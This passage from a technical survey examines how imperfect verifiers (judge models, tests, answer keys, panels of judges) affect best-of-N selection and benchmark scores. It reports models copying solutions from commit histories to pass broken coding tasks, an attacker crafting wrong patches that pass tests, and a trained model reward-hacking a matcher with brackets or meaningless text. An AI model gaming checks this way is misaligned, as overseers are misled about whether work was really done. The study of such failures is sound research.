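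The rows also show why a judge can appear to work well on an easy benchmark. At an 80% solve rate, even the random judge's accepted answers are 88% correct, but 80% of the generator's answers would be correct without any judge.

#### Grading proofs

Proofs are harder to grade than final answers because one invalid step can ruin a convincing argument. In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) measured how many invalid proofs a judge accepts if it may reject only a small share of the valid ones. They used problems with known solutions but hid the solutions from the judges. They chose weaker models to imitate problems too hard for the judge to solve.

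Their method, OSVerify, first asks a model to look for possible errors in the whole proof and in its parts. It then asks separately whether each suspected error is real and serious enough to invalidate the proof. The table gives the false positive rates with GPT-5 mini in both roles.

| Valid proofs rejected, at most | Competition problems, single judge | Competition problems, OSVerify | Research problems, single judge | Research problems, OSVerify |
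|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100% | 17% | 100% | 40% |
| 10% | 37% | 13% | 57% | 35% |

The single judge gives one verdict and has no threshold to adjust. It rejected more than 5% of the valid proofs, so it could meet the 5% limit only by accepting every proof. The rates for OSVerify are probably optimistic, because Nie and colleagues chose its thresholds on the same proofs they used to measure the error rates.

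These rates affect how many proofs human reviewers have to read. Suppose 5% of the candidate proofs are valid, and the verifier rejects 10% of the valid ones. On research problems, reviewers would read about 13 accepted proofs for each valid one with the single judge and about 8 with OSVerify, compared with 20 without a filter.

### Tests for software repairs

For real software projects, most audits count flawed tasks instead of wrong verdicts. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (February 2026) audited the 27.6% of that benchmark's tasks that models often failed. At least 59.4% of the audited tasks, or at least 16% of the whole benchmark, had tests that reject working solutions. These percentages are not false negative rates for patches, because a flawed test, such as one that requires a particular function name, may reject only some correct patches.

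Tests on the same benchmark also accept wrong patches. Gupta and Joshi describe an automated attacker that tried to write patches that passed the tests but were known to be wrong. It succeeded on 18.4% of the sampled tasks with one attempt, and on 28.5% when it could keep trying. An ordinary coding agent isn't trying to fool the tests, so the false positive rate on its patches could be much lower.

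Adding tests does not reliably fix this. When a language model wrote new tests to catch the bad patches, 61.9% of the tests also rejected the correct patch.

OpenAI at first recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise*, pass rates on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then reviewed the tasks, found about 30% of them broken and withdrew the recommendation. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes the faulty tasks as too strict, too vague or misleading. A separate audit of the full set, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, judged 15–24% of tasks unsolvable because the instructions were ambiguous or the tests too narrow. Some tests required class names that the instructions never mentioned.

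If 30% of the tasks were impossible, no model could pass 80%, so some models must be passing broken tasks, perhaps by guessing the missing detail or by having seen the original solution. The Decoder also reports that some models had copied solutions from the projects' commit histories. A pass on a broken task is weak evidence that the model can solve the problem as stated.

### When the answer key is wrong

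A matcher that compares answers perfectly can still be wrong if the key has the wrong answer to a question. It then rejects every correct answer to that question, so t is zero. If the generator sometimes produces the key's wrong answer, drawing more samples only gives it more chances to do so.

Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *TheoPhysEval*, found errors in expert solutions. They collected 50 unpublished research calculations from physicists and compared five AI agents' answers with the experts' results. They asked for numerical answers because a judge model comparing formulas would have added its own errors. GPT-6 Astra at first seemed to have failed several problems because the experts' solutions contained subtle mistakes. After the experts re-examined and corrected their solutions, Astra's answer to each of these problems proved right, and its final score was 49 out of 50.

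As a model improves, a larger share of its apparent errors comes from mistakes in the answer key. Suppose the key is wrong on 5% of questions and the model never gives the same wrong answer as the key. If the model is right 60% of the time, 7% of its apparent errors are correct answers that the key rejected. If it is right 98% of the time, the share is 71%.

In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists examine 308 apparent errors on six physics benchmarks. The question or answer key was flawed in 194 cases, and the grader failed to recognise a correct answer in 95. The model had made a real mistake in only 19. One grader gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the key had the same quantity written as √6P/18.

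These percentages are shares of apparent errors, not of all correct answers. On four of the benchmarks, the physicists reviewed only questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed on every attempt. Even so, they found flaws in 86 of the 202 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test written by experts in many fields. Ansari and colleagues also cite an earlier audit by FutureHouse, a research organisation, which judged about 30% of that test's chemistry and biology answers likely to be wrong.

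Removing the flawed physics questions raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 47.3% to 78.7%. Nearly all of that rise comes from the smaller number of questions, since the old score equals about 96 correct answers out of 202 and the new one 91 out of 116. A condensed-matter physics benchmark gives a fairer comparison because the physicists repaired 29 of its 50 questions and removed only one. The score on that benchmark rose from 61.0% to 87.2% with the same grading method.

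Audits that start from rejected answers miss cases where a model's wrong answer matches a wrong key. Such matches should be rare for the long numerical answers in *TheoPhysEval*, but they could be common on multiple-choice questions, which have few possible wrong answers.

### Using one checker to select and to grade

If the same tests choose an answer and then grade it, every accepted answer counts as correct. The reported accuracy is then 1 − (1 − s)^N, the chance that the verifier accepts anything, while the success formula still gives the true accuracy. Here are both for the earlier mix of easy questions (a 40% solve rate) and hard ones (2%), with t = 0.9 and f = 0.1:

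| Draws | Reported accuracy | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 19% |
| 4 | 64% | 41% |
| 16 | 93% | 50% |
| 64 | 100% | 51% |

Between 16 and 64 draws, the reported figure rises by seven points, while the true figure rises by about one. Someone who saw only the reported figures would conclude that extra sampling had nearly solved the benchmark.

Test errors also distort coverage when tests decide which samples are correct. Wrong patches that pass raise the 56% coverage that Brown and colleagues reported on SWE-bench Lite, and working patches that the tests reject lower it.

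Comparisons between models can also mislead. With enough draws, reported accuracy approaches 100% for any model whose answers the verifier sometimes accepts, so a weak model appears to match a strong one. Stroebl and colleagues note that they would have missed the gap between weak and strong models if they had used the original HumanEval and MBPP tests both to select and to grade programs.

Huang and colleagues used a small language model, fine-tuned to compare answers, as the matcher that rewarded another model's mathematics answers during training. Fine-tuning had made the matcher more accurate on a fixed set of answers. After about 450 training steps, the reward surged, but the share of answers that GPT-4o judged correct did not rise with it and later fell steeply. The model being trained had learned to answer with a single bracket or long stretches of meaningless text, which the matcher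 accepted.

A second grader can expose such a gap even if it makes mistakes itself. Suppose it accepts a share t₂ of the correct answers that the system returns and a share f₂ of the wrong ones. The true accuracy is then

(share accepted − f₂) / (t₂ − f₂).

The random judge on MATH-500 has t₂ = 0.931 and f₂ = 0.507. At those rates, a system whose answers pass 80% of the time is right about 69% of the time. Correcting the pass rate this way also multiplies its sampling error by 2.4, because t₂ and f₂ are close together.

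Both rates must be measured on answers that the first checker has already selected. The first checker mistakenly accepted the wrong answers in that group, and the second grader may accept them more often than it accepts wrong answers in general.

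## Repeated checks and shared mistakes

If a checker sometimes errs at random, an obvious remedy is to run it several times and go by the majority. Suppose each check gives the wrong verdict with probability 10%, independently of the others. A majority of three is wrong only if at least two of the checks are wrong, which has probability 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³, or 2.8%. The gain in precision is largest on hard questions, where wrong answers far outnumber correct ones:

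| Checks per answer | Wrong verdicts | Precision at a 20% solve rate | Precision at a 2% solve rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 69% | 16% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 90% | 41% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 97% | 70% |
| 9 | 0.09% | 99.6% | 96% |

If errors are independent across runs, a majority vote over nine runs of a mediocre checker could replace one run of an excellent checker. Even then, voting reduces only mistakes that a single check makes less than half the time. If each check accepts 60% of wrong answers, a majority vote of nine checks accepts 73% of them.

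### Why checks repeat their mistakes

Test suites and reward models usually give the same verdict on every run. Judge models can vary from call to call. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* ran its judges at temperature 0, which removes this randomness, so a second call would repeat the first. Even when a judge's verdicts vary, an argument convincing enough to pass once will probably pass again.

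New samples can repeat a mistake too. An answer matcher that compares only final answers gives every copy of a wrong answer the same label. Suppose a checker accepts every correct answer and 10% of wrong ones, the solve rate is 20%, and all the wrong answers to a question are the same. If the checker errs independently on each draw, an accepted answer is correct 71% of the time. If its verdict depends only on the final answer, it always accepts the wrong answer on 10% of questions and always rejects it on the rest. With unlimited draws, accuracy is then 20% on the questions where it accepts the wrong answer and 100% on the others, which averages to 92%.

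Fixed errors can lower accuracy less than fresh ones when the system checks each answer once, because they affect fewer questions. But repeated checks can't remove fixed errors. Taking the majority of three checks would raise accuracy from 71% to 90% with fresh errors and leave it at 92% with fixed ones.

### A separate acceptance probability for each answer

Iyengar covers both extremes, and everything between them, by giving each answer its own acceptance probability q. This is the chance that one call to the verifier accepts that particular answer. For a given q, the calls are independent. The majority of k calls, with k odd, accepts the answer with probability

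B_k(q) = the chance of more than k/2 acceptances in k calls.

The average of B_k(q) over correct answers is T_k, the true positive rate of the majority vote, and the average over wrong answers is F_k, its false positive rate. With one call, these equal t and f.

As k grows, the majority vote accepts every answer with q above one half and rejects every answer with q below it. Extra calls remove the randomness in the verdicts, but the vote still accepts any wrong answer that most calls accept. If every q is 0 or 1, extra calls change nothing because every call already gives the same verdict on a given answer.

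The table shows the false positive rate of a majority vote when a single check accepts 10% of wrong answers. The middle column assumes that q follows a beta distribution, the family Iyengar uses, with a correlation of 0.5 between two verdicts on the same wrong answer.

| Checks | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.5 | Every check repeats the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 8.8% | 10% |
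| 5 | 0.9% | 8.4% | 10% |
| No limit | 0% | 7.7% | 10% |

#### When extra checks lower precision

With k calls per answer, the odds that an accepted answer is correct are

p/(1 − p) × T_k/F_k.

Precision is therefore lower with k calls than with one exactly when

F_k/F_1 > T_k/T_1,

that is, when voting increases wrong acceptances by a larger factor than right ones. The solve rate makes no difference to the condition. A rise in the false positive rate isn't enough by itself, because the true positive rate may rise faster.

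Iyengar gives an example of each case, both with a solve rate of 40%. In both, 60% of the wrong answers have q = 0.75 and the rest have q = 0.05, so one call accepts 47% of wrong answers and an unlimited number of calls accepts 60%. The examples differ only in the q values of the correct answers. The table gives the precision for each example, including for three and nine calls.

| Calls | 90% of correct answers always pass, 10% never do | Every correct answer has q = 0.6 |
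|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56.1% | 46.0% |
| 3 | 54.1% | 45.9% |
| 9 | 51.3% | 46.1% |
| No limit | 50.0% | 52.6% |

If each correct answer either passes every check or fails every check, voting across repeated checks can't recover the ones that fail, and it lets in more wrong answers. If every correct answer passes 60% of checks, voting accepts all of them with enough calls, but nine calls are too few for a visible gain.

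These figures assume unlimited draws. With a small sampling budget, extra calls also change how often the verifier accepts nothing.

### Nine calls to eight judges

Iyengar measured these quantities for the eight judge models described earlier. Each call went to a judge picked at random, so q is the share of the eight judges that accept an answer.

| | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted, nine calls against one | 53.4% against 50.7% (× 1.05) | × 0.75 |
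| Correct answers accepted, nine calls against one | 95.5% against 93.1% (× 1.03) | × 1.07 |
| Questions on which nine calls lower the precision | 61% | at most 14% |
| Change in final accuracy | −0.3 to +0.1 points | +1.2 to +4.8 points |

On MATH-500, wrong acceptances grew by a slightly larger factor than correct ones, so the condition for lower precision barely held. Nine calls to the judges left average precision per question at about 72% and hardly changed final accuracy.

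Shared mistakes explain this. A third of the 11,015 wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of the eight judges. If each judge had independently accepted 50.7% of wrong answers, that share would have been about 15%. The judges also rejected some of the same correct answers. With independent errors, nine calls would have accepted more than 99.9% of the correct answers instead of 95.5%.

On GPQA, voting reduced the number of wrong answers accepted by a quarter and increased the number of correct answers accepted by 7%. Average precision per question rose from 56.9% to 63.8%. Final accuracy rose by 1.2 points with 4 answers per question, 3.3 points with 16 and 4.8 points with 64. The gain grows with the number of answers because accepting wrong answers does little harm when there are few answers per question.

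A forecast for GPQA based on the judges' average error rates was 10.0 points for 64 answers, about twice the actual figure. Averaging hid that the judges' error rates varied with question difficulty. When Iyengar instead used the measured acceptance rates of individual answers to a separate set of questions, the forecast was within 0.2 points of the actual figure.

#### One judge five times, or five judges once

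Random calls to eight models are more varied than repeated calls to one. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* compares the best single judge, scoring each answer either once or with five different prompts, with the five most accurate judges.

| Scores used to select an answer | MATH-500 | GPQA | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best judge, one score | 90.2% | 61.1% | 79.5% |
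| Best judge, five prompts | 88.1% | 57.2% | 80.8% |
| Five most accurate judges | 93.4% | 65.2% | 85.4% |

The paper's text reports an average gain of about one point from the extra scores, but its table shows losses on two of the three benchmarks. Reward models showed a similar pattern. Using different judges helped on all three benchmarks, although identifying the most accurate judges required an answer key.

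According to *FUSE* (Lee, Ma and colleagues, 2026), the average of one verifier's repeated scores for an answer approaches its expected score for that answer, so repetition reduces noise but doesn't change the verifier's average tendency to favour correct answers. This can improve the ranking if noise was hiding a real difference between correct and wrong answers, but it can't create a difference where the verifier's expected scores have none.

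### How many independent judges a panel is worth

Statisticians summarise shared errors with an effective number of judges. For n judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ,

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

With ρ = 0, every judge counts in full. With any positive ρ, the number can't exceed 1/ρ, however large the panel.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families as judges of whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes the panel equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. Its majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, barely above the best single model's 71.8%. In a simulation with the same individual error rates but independent votes, the majority was right about 94% of the time. All nine judges were wrong on 5.1% of the items, and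 when all nine agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time.

Kohli treated the majority label from 100 people as correct and deliberately included many items on which people disagreed. Some of the shared errors may therefore be defensible readings. The panel also classified sentence pairs instead of checking sampled answers, so the correlation may differ in best-of-N.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested judges that picked the better of two responses. Five small open models, each with two prompts, had an average error correlation of 0.21, which made the ten judges equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were far more accurate, at 91–93%, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Their majority vote was right 93.3% of the time, compared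 with about 98% for three independent judges of the same accuracy. Using different companies' models didn't help much, because errors were about as correlated between providers as among Google's own models.

Wrong reference labels can make judges appear to share errors, because every judge that disagrees with a wrong label is counted as wrong. Hossain and colleagues found that flipping up to 10% of the labels at random hardly changed the correlation for their ten open-model judges. But those judges were wrong on more than a third of the pairs, and the effect is much larger for accurate judges. If 4% of the labels were wrong and judges with 92% measured accuracy otherwise erred independently, their errors would still appear to have a correlation of 0.43. The high figure for the strongest models may therefore be partly due to wrong labels.

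Adding the five small models, with one prompt each, to a panel of six stronger ones doubled the effective number from 1.9 to 3.8. The majority vote of this mixed panel was right 91.5% of the time, below the 93.3% of the three most accurate judges. The effective number measures how much independent information the votes carry, and a weaker judge can add independent votes that are often wrong.

### A consistent checker that measures the wrong thing

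Hou's experiment with flipped labels included a checker that judged responses only by their format. Repeated checks of the same response would always agree, but best-of-32 with this checker was right 21.3% of the time, compared with 20.9% for a single unchecked answer.

In Hou's figures for the GSM8K test questions, the model used the required format in 94.2% of its responses, including essentially all of the correct ones. The format check therefore accepted nearly all correct responses (t close to 100%) but also about 93% of incorrect ones (f). Of the responses it accepted, 19.4% were correct, compared with 18.3% of all responses.

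For selection, this checker was no more useful than one with half of its labels flipped, which gave 21.1%. In training, however, consistent errors have a consistent effect on what the model learns. When Hou rewarded the model for format alone, the share of responses in the right format rose to 97%, but accuracy on the test questions rose only to 26.0% in one run and 22.5% in the other, compared with 44.4% after training with accurate labels.

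### Combining verifiers without an answer key

Different verifiers are more useful than repeated calls, but their quality varies, and a simple average gives a poor verifier as much weight as a good one. If their errors are independent once we know whether the answer is correct, the right way to combine their verdicts is to multiply odds:

odds of being correct = p/(1 − p) × one factor for each verifier.

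Each independent verifier's verdict multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by t/f if it accepts the answer and by (1 − t)/(1 − f) if it rejects it, where t and f are the rates at which the verifier accepts correct and wrong answers. At a solve rate of 20%, two acceptances from independent verifiers with t = 0.9 and f = 0.1 give odds of 0.25 × 9 × 9, or a 95% chance that the answer is correct. If the second verifier always gives the same verdict as the first, its acceptance adds no information, and the chance is 69%, the same as after one acceptance. Combining verdicts as if they were independent therefore overstates the chance that an accepted answer is correct when the verifiers share mistakes.

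#### Estimating accuracy from agreement

The formula needs t and f for each verifier, which normally requires labelled answers. But agreement between verifiers also carries information about their accuracy. With independent errors, the covariance of verdicts i and j is

p(1 − p) × J_i × J_j,

where J = t − f. Three verifiers give three covariances, which is enough to solve for each J if p is known:

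J_1² = (covariance of 1 and 2) × (covariance of 1 and 3) / (p(1 − p) × covariance of 2 and 3).

For example, suppose p = 0.5 and the covariances are 0.12 for verifiers 1 and 2, 0.08 for 1 and 3, and 0.06 for 2 and 3. Then J_1 is 0.8, J_2 is 0.6 and J_3 is 0.4. Reversing the sign of every J would give the same covariances, so the method must also assume that most verifiers do better than chance.

Shared mistakes distort these estimates. If verifiers 1 and 2 share errors that raise their covariance to 0.15, their estimated J values rise to 0.89 and 0.67, while the estimate for verifier 3 falls to 0.36. The method would then give more weight to the two verifiers that share errors and less to the independent one.

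#### Weaver and FUSE

Weaver, the method from *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, estimates verifiers' accuracy from their agreement in this way. It uses labels for about 1% of the questions to estimate the share of correct answers and to set the thresholds that turn scores into verdicts. It drops verifiers that accept nearly all answers or almost none, if that rate doesn't match the share of correct answers. It then assumes that the remaining verifiers' errors are independent, given whether the answer is correct.

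FUSE uses no labels. It assumes independence only within each group of three verifiers, and it checks for signs that this assumption fails. If the assumption holds, the ratio of a three-way covariance to a two-way covariance depends only on the third verifier. FUSE chooses thresholds that make these ratios as stable as possible. It then uses every group of three to estimate how likely each answer is to be correct, averages the estimates, and fits a weighted combination of the original scores to the averages.

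Lee and colleagues compared the methods on the Weaver data, with 100 answers per question from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. They also compared them on two harder sets, with 50 answers per question. Gemini 3 Pro answered questions from Humanity's Last Exam, and a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model answered problems from the shortlist for the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO).

| Selection method | GPQA Diamond | MATH-500 | Humanity's Last Exam | IMO shortlist |
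|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 42.3% | 78.0% | 52.1% | 53.3% |
| Best single verifier, chosen with the answer key | 50.8% | 87.2% | 53.5% | 59.7% |
| Plain average of all verifiers | 57.6% | 92.4% | 51.4% | 63.8% |
| Weaver | 64.1% | 93.4% | 51.2% | 62.1% |
| FUSE | 64.4% | 92.8% | 54.3% | 63.8% |

Weighting the verifiers scored about seven points higher than a plain average on GPQA Diamond and one point or less higher on MATH-500. On the IMO problems, the verifiers were about equally good and their errors were nearly independent, so a plain average was already close to the best combination. On Humanity's Last Exam, the average and Weaver did worse than picking an answer at random. FUSE gained 2.2 points there, but with 649 questions its score has a standard error of about two points.

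The independence assumptions don't hold exactly. Lee and colleagues found large correlations among the reward models in the Weaver data, even when looking only at correct answers or only at wrong ones. An older method that assumes independence throughout did worse than the plain average in seven of ten settings. Weaver and FUSE can work without full independence, probably because they drop or adjust verifiers first.

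Some of Weaver's reported results are also uncertain. The Weaver paper reports 72.1% accuracy on GPQA Diamond, but Lee and colleagues got 64.1% when they ran the published code. On the full GPQA set, the same code gave 66.4%, but when Iyengar selected the answer with the highest Weaver score, accuracy was only about 43%, no better than picking at random.

Weighting also helps little when the verifiers are similar. Kohli's nine judges all had error rates between 28% and 36%, and the better voting methods closed at most 11% of the gap to independent voting, even with access to the correct labels. No weighting of these votes can distinguish a wrong answer from a correct one that gets the same verdicts.

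Another approach is to give less weight to agreement among judges that tend to make the same mistakes. Hossain and colleagues found that this worked for some patterns of error but not others. They then used 100 labelled examples to choose among several voting rules on each of eight fact-checking datasets, and chose a plain majority vote every time.

### What random flips can stand in for

Researchers often simulate an imperfect checker by randomly flipping ground-truth labels. This is a fair substitute for errors that change between runs, such as those from flaky tests or a judge's random choice of words. It is also enough to test the success formula on a single question, where only t and f matter.

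Simulating a verifier's errors by flipping correct verdicts at random is a poor way to test a method that repeats its checks or combines several verifiers. If the simulation draws a new flip for every check, a majority vote over five checks reduces a 10% false positive rate to 0.9%. If the checks' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the rate falls only to 8.4%. A simulated panel of verifiers with independent flips has the same flaw, because its members make the same mistake only by chance.

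With one check per answer, random flips can instead underestimate accuracy. They spread false positives over all questions, so a system that draws enough answers eventually gets one on almost every question. In the earlier example with identical wrong answers, fresh flips gave an accuracy of 71% and fixed errors gave 92%. A simulation can reproduce fixed errors by deciding once for each distinct answer whether to flip its label, then using the resulting label for every copy.

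Even fixed flips can't show whether training or copied examples will spread a particular mistake, because the flips don't depend on the answer's content. Testing for that requires a real checker's verdicts and an answer key to identify the checker's errors.

Running a checker twice on the wrong answers in a small labelled sample, and counting how often both runs accept the same answer, can show how far its errors are from independent. If each run accepts 10% of the wrong answers, both will accept about 1% when the errors are independent, 5.5% when their correlation is 0.5, and 10% when the second run always repeats the first. The same count for two different judges shows how much the second judge adds.

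## Choosing the budget, the threshold and the selection rule

A small labelled sample can show whether a checker repeats its mistakes, and it can also help a developer decide how many answers to draw, which model to draw them from and how strict the checker should be. These choices depend on one another. A strict threshold works well only with enough draws, and an expensive model may leave no money for a second draw. Iyengar built a planner, SPLIT, that makes the choices together.

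### Planning from a labelled pilot

SPLIT works in four steps:

1. Draw a pilot. For each calibration question, draw between 8 and 64 answers from every available model, run the verifier on them, and label each answer correct or wrong.
2. Estimate how solve rates vary between questions, how often two models fail on the same questions, and the verifier's t and f. If the verifier is a judge model, also estimate how often repeated calls agree about the same answer.
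3. List the configurations that fit the budget. Each one specifies the models, the number of answers from each, and either the number of judge calls per answer or the acceptance threshold.
4. Predict each configuration's accuracy by averaging the success formula over the estimated mix of questions, and use the configuration with the highest prediction.

Iyengar calibrated the planner on half of each benchmark's questions and tested it on the other half. The test measured regret, which is how many percentage points the chosen configuration fell short of the best one in hindsight.

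| Setting | Regret of SPLIT | Regret of fixed rules |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, simulated verifier | 0.54 | Always use the strongest model: 12.35 |
| CodeContests, public tests | 0.62 | Always use the strongest model: 0.94 |
| MATH-500, judge models | 0.06 | One judge call per answer: 0.10; nine calls: 1.69 |
| GPQA, judge models | 0.02 | One judge call per answer: 2.58; nine calls: 3.84 |
| SWE-bench Verified, patch verifier | 0.33 | Always use a threshold of 0.5: 2.62; never filter: 3.58 |

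Over all the settings, SPLIT's regret ranged from 0.02 to about 0.8 points, while every fixed rule lost at least 2.5 points somewhere.

Some of these comparisons overstate the planner's advantage. The 12-point loss on MATH arose because, at small budgets, a single answer from Llama-3-70B exceeded the budget, so the rule returned no answer. A developer would have switched to a smaller model. On CodeContests, the difference between 0.62 and 0.94 could be due to chance. When Iyengar priced every model's tokens equally, always using the strongest model was the best policy, and SPLIT was half a point behind.

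The SWE-bench figure comes from a version of SPLIT that lets the verifier's error rates vary between issues. A version that pooled these rates across issues had a regret of 2.36, hardly better than the fixed threshold. Iyengar's automatic method for choosing between the two versions had a regret of 0.56. The planner mainly helps developers avoid a bad choice in an unfamiliar setting. A developer who already knows which simple rule suits the task may gain little from it.

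SPLIT can choose a good configuration even when its forecasts are poor, because an error that affects every configuration equally doesn't change their ranking. On CodeContests, its largest forecast error at each budget averaged between 3 and 9 points, but its regret was 0.2 to 1.2 points.

A developer who needs the forecast itself may do better with a simple power law fitted to the pilot results. On MATH and CodeContests, the power law's coverage forecasts were off by 2.6 points on average, and SPLIT's by 3.3. As described earlier, the power law was also more accurate than SPLIT for highest-score selection, but less accurate for accept/reject selection.

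The pilot can require a lot of labelling. On CodeContests it used 32 programs for each of 70 tasks, or 2,240 labelled programs per model. Running tests on that many programs is cheap, but paying experts to grade that many proofs would be expensive. Any mistakes in the labels carry over into the plan, which also assumes that future questions and models resemble those in the pilot. Iyengar used a few of the oldest of 175 SWE-bench agent systems to forecast the coverage of the whole pool, but every method's forecast was much too low because the later systems were far stronger.

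### A threshold for each number of draws

The best threshold depends on how many answers the system draws. Suppose the system uses the earlier 0-to-10 judge on a question with a 20% solve rate. A threshold of 5 gives t = 0.9 and f = 0.2, and a threshold of 9 gives t = 0.5 and f = 0. The system returns the first accepted answer, and an empty result counts as a failure.

| Draws | No filter | Threshold of 5 | Threshold of 9 |
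|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 18% | 10% |
| 2 | 20% | 30% | 19% |
| 4 | 20% | 43% | 34% |
| 8 | 20% | 51% | 57% |
| 16 | 20% | 53% | 81% |

With one draw, not filtering is best. With two to six draws, the lenient threshold is best because the strict one too often accepts nothing. With seven or more draws, the strict threshold is best.

SPLIT's choices on SWE-bench Verified followed the same order. It used no filter with one patch per issue, a lenient threshold with two patches, and a stricter one with four or more. With one patch, a threshold of 0.5 would have caused the loss described earlier. However, the strictest threshold was not always best for large budgets, and the version with pooled error rates wrongly chose it at 16 patches.

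A developer may not need a threshold. With 16 patches, choosing the highest-scoring one beat the best fixed threshold by 4.4 points. The planner's options in this test did not include choosing by highest score. A threshold is still necessary if the system must stop early or be able to return nothing.

### Moving saved draws to unsolved questions

Stopping at the first accepted answer saves draws without lowering the success rate, and the system can use those draws on questions that still have no accepted answer.

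Iyengar simulated this on CodeContests. In the table, "re-planning" means that after each rejection the system updates its estimates, then draws the next answer from the model and question with the best chance of a correct acceptance per unit of budget. A budget of 1 covers roughly one answer from an 8-billion-parameter model.

| Average budget per task | Fixed plan | Stop early, share the savings | Stop early, share the savings and re-plan |
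|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.90% | 2.98% | 3.16% |
| 16 | 7.14% | 7.16% | 7.82% |
| 64 | 11.04% | 11.68% | 11.61% |
| 256 | 15.31% | 16.03% | 16.03% |

Sharing the budget left over from early stopping and re-planning raised success by 0.56 points on average, with a 95% interval from 0.30 to 0.80. Early stopping and sharing without re-planning accounts for about 0.37 of those points, and the remaining difference is not statistically significant. Leaving out re-planning also makes the policy easier to adopt, because the stopping rule needs only the verifier's verdicts and not the labelled pilot that re-planning requires.

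The gain could be larger on other benchmarks, but so could the harm. In the earlier mix of easy questions (a 40% solve rate) and hard ones (2%), with t = 0.9 and f = 0.1, a system that always draws four answers per question succeeds 41% of the time. If it stops at the first accepted answer and uses the leftover draws on questions that don't have one yet, it can draw up to eight answers per question within the same total budget, and it succeeds 47% of the time. But the share of questions with a wrong accepted answer rises from 23% to 34%, because most of the extra draws go to hard questions. If a wrong answer is as harmful as a right one is useful, reusing the leftover draws makes this system worse.

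Iyengar's re-planning rule does not account for the risk that the checker accepts a wrong answer and ends work on the task. On CodeContests this risk was small because the public tests rarely accept wrong programs.

### Combining scores with agreement

When answers are short enough to compare, the system can use both the verifier's scores and the agreement between answers. The simplest way to combine them is the weighted vote described earlier, which adds up the scores for each distinct answer.

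Weighted voting can work badly if the scores are on an unsuitable scale. *Majority of the Bests* (Rakhsha, Madan and colleagues, 2025) compared selection rules with 128 answers per question. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, weighted voting with a reward model called GRM was right on 36% to 55% of questions, depending on the generator. A plain vote among the same answers was right on 76% to 79%. Negative scores are one possible cause, because they make agreement count against an answer. For example, five copies of an answer scoring −1 each total −5, which is lower than the total for a single answer scoring −2.

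Voting also depends on a matcher that recognises when two answers are the same. Suppose five of nine answers are correct, three written as "1/2" and two as "0.5", and the other four give the same wrong number. If the matcher treats the two correct forms as different, the wrong answer wins four votes to three. Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers*, found that plain and weighted voting both became much less accurate as the matcher made more mistakes.

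Kim and colleagues trained a small verifier that reads the generator's internal representations of all the sampled answers together and estimates how likely each is to be correct. It raised best-of-64 accuracy on mathematics problems by up to 6% compared with strong alternatives. The method needs a large set of training questions with known answers, as well as access to the generator's internals, which most commercial models don't provide.

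#### How Majority of the Bests works

Majority of the Bests uses only the order of the scores, so their scale doesn't matter. Best-of-N returns whichever answer happens to score highest in one sample, and another sample might give a different winner. The method estimates which answer would win most often, without drawing any more answers:

1. Draw N answers and score them.
2. Form many groups of m answers by picking at random from the N, allowing repeats.
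3. Find the highest-scoring answer in each group.
4. Return the final answer that wins the most groups.

This reuse of one sample to imitate many is called bootstrapping. The system can use a formula instead of forming the groups. If answers are ranked from 1 (lowest score) to N (highest), the answer at rank k has the highest score in a fraction (k/N)^m − ((k − 1)/N)^m of the groups.

Suppose there are eight answers to a question whose correct answer is 15, and m = 2:

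| Rank by score | Answer | Share of groups won |
|---|---|---|
| 8 (highest) | 18 | 23% |
| 7 | 15 | 20% |
| 6 | 15 | 17% |
| 5 | 12 | 14% |
| 4 | 15 | 11% |
| 3 | 12 | 8% |
| 2 | 12 | 5% |
| 1 (lowest) | 12 | 2% |

Best-of-N returns 18, and a majority vote returns 12. Majority of the Bests returns 15, which wins 48% of the groups, while 12 wins 28% and 18 wins 23%.

The group size m sets the balance between agreement and scores. With m = 1, the method is a plain majority vote. With m = N, the top-scoring answer appears in at least 63% of groups and wins every group it appears in, so the method returns the same answer as best-of-N. Rakhsha and colleagues also describe an automatic way to choose m, by looking for a value where a small change hardly affects the shares. Setting m to the square root of N worked about as well.

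#### When the commonest winner is right

The method works when the correct answer wins more groups than any other answer, even if it loses many of them. With a yes/no verifier and large groups, this amounts to a majority vote among the accepted answers. The verifier's precision limits the accuracy of a system that returns the first accepted answer, but a majority vote can exceed that limit.

The effect of voting among accepted answers depends on whether the wrong answers agree, as the earlier mix of easy and hard questions shows. Precision was 86% on the easy questions and 16% on the hard ones, so first-accepted selection levels off at 51%. If all the wrong answers to a question are the same, voting among many accepted answers raises accuracy to 100% on the easy questions but lowers it to zero on the hard ones, for an average of 50%. If the wrong answers all differ, the correct answer is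 the most common even on the hard questions, and accuracy approaches 100% on both.

The method can also fail when the verifier is excellent but correct answers are rare. Suppose only one of 128 sampled answers is correct, and it has the highest score. Best-of-N returns that answer, but with m = 11 only about 8% of the groups contain it, so a wrong answer will probably win more groups.

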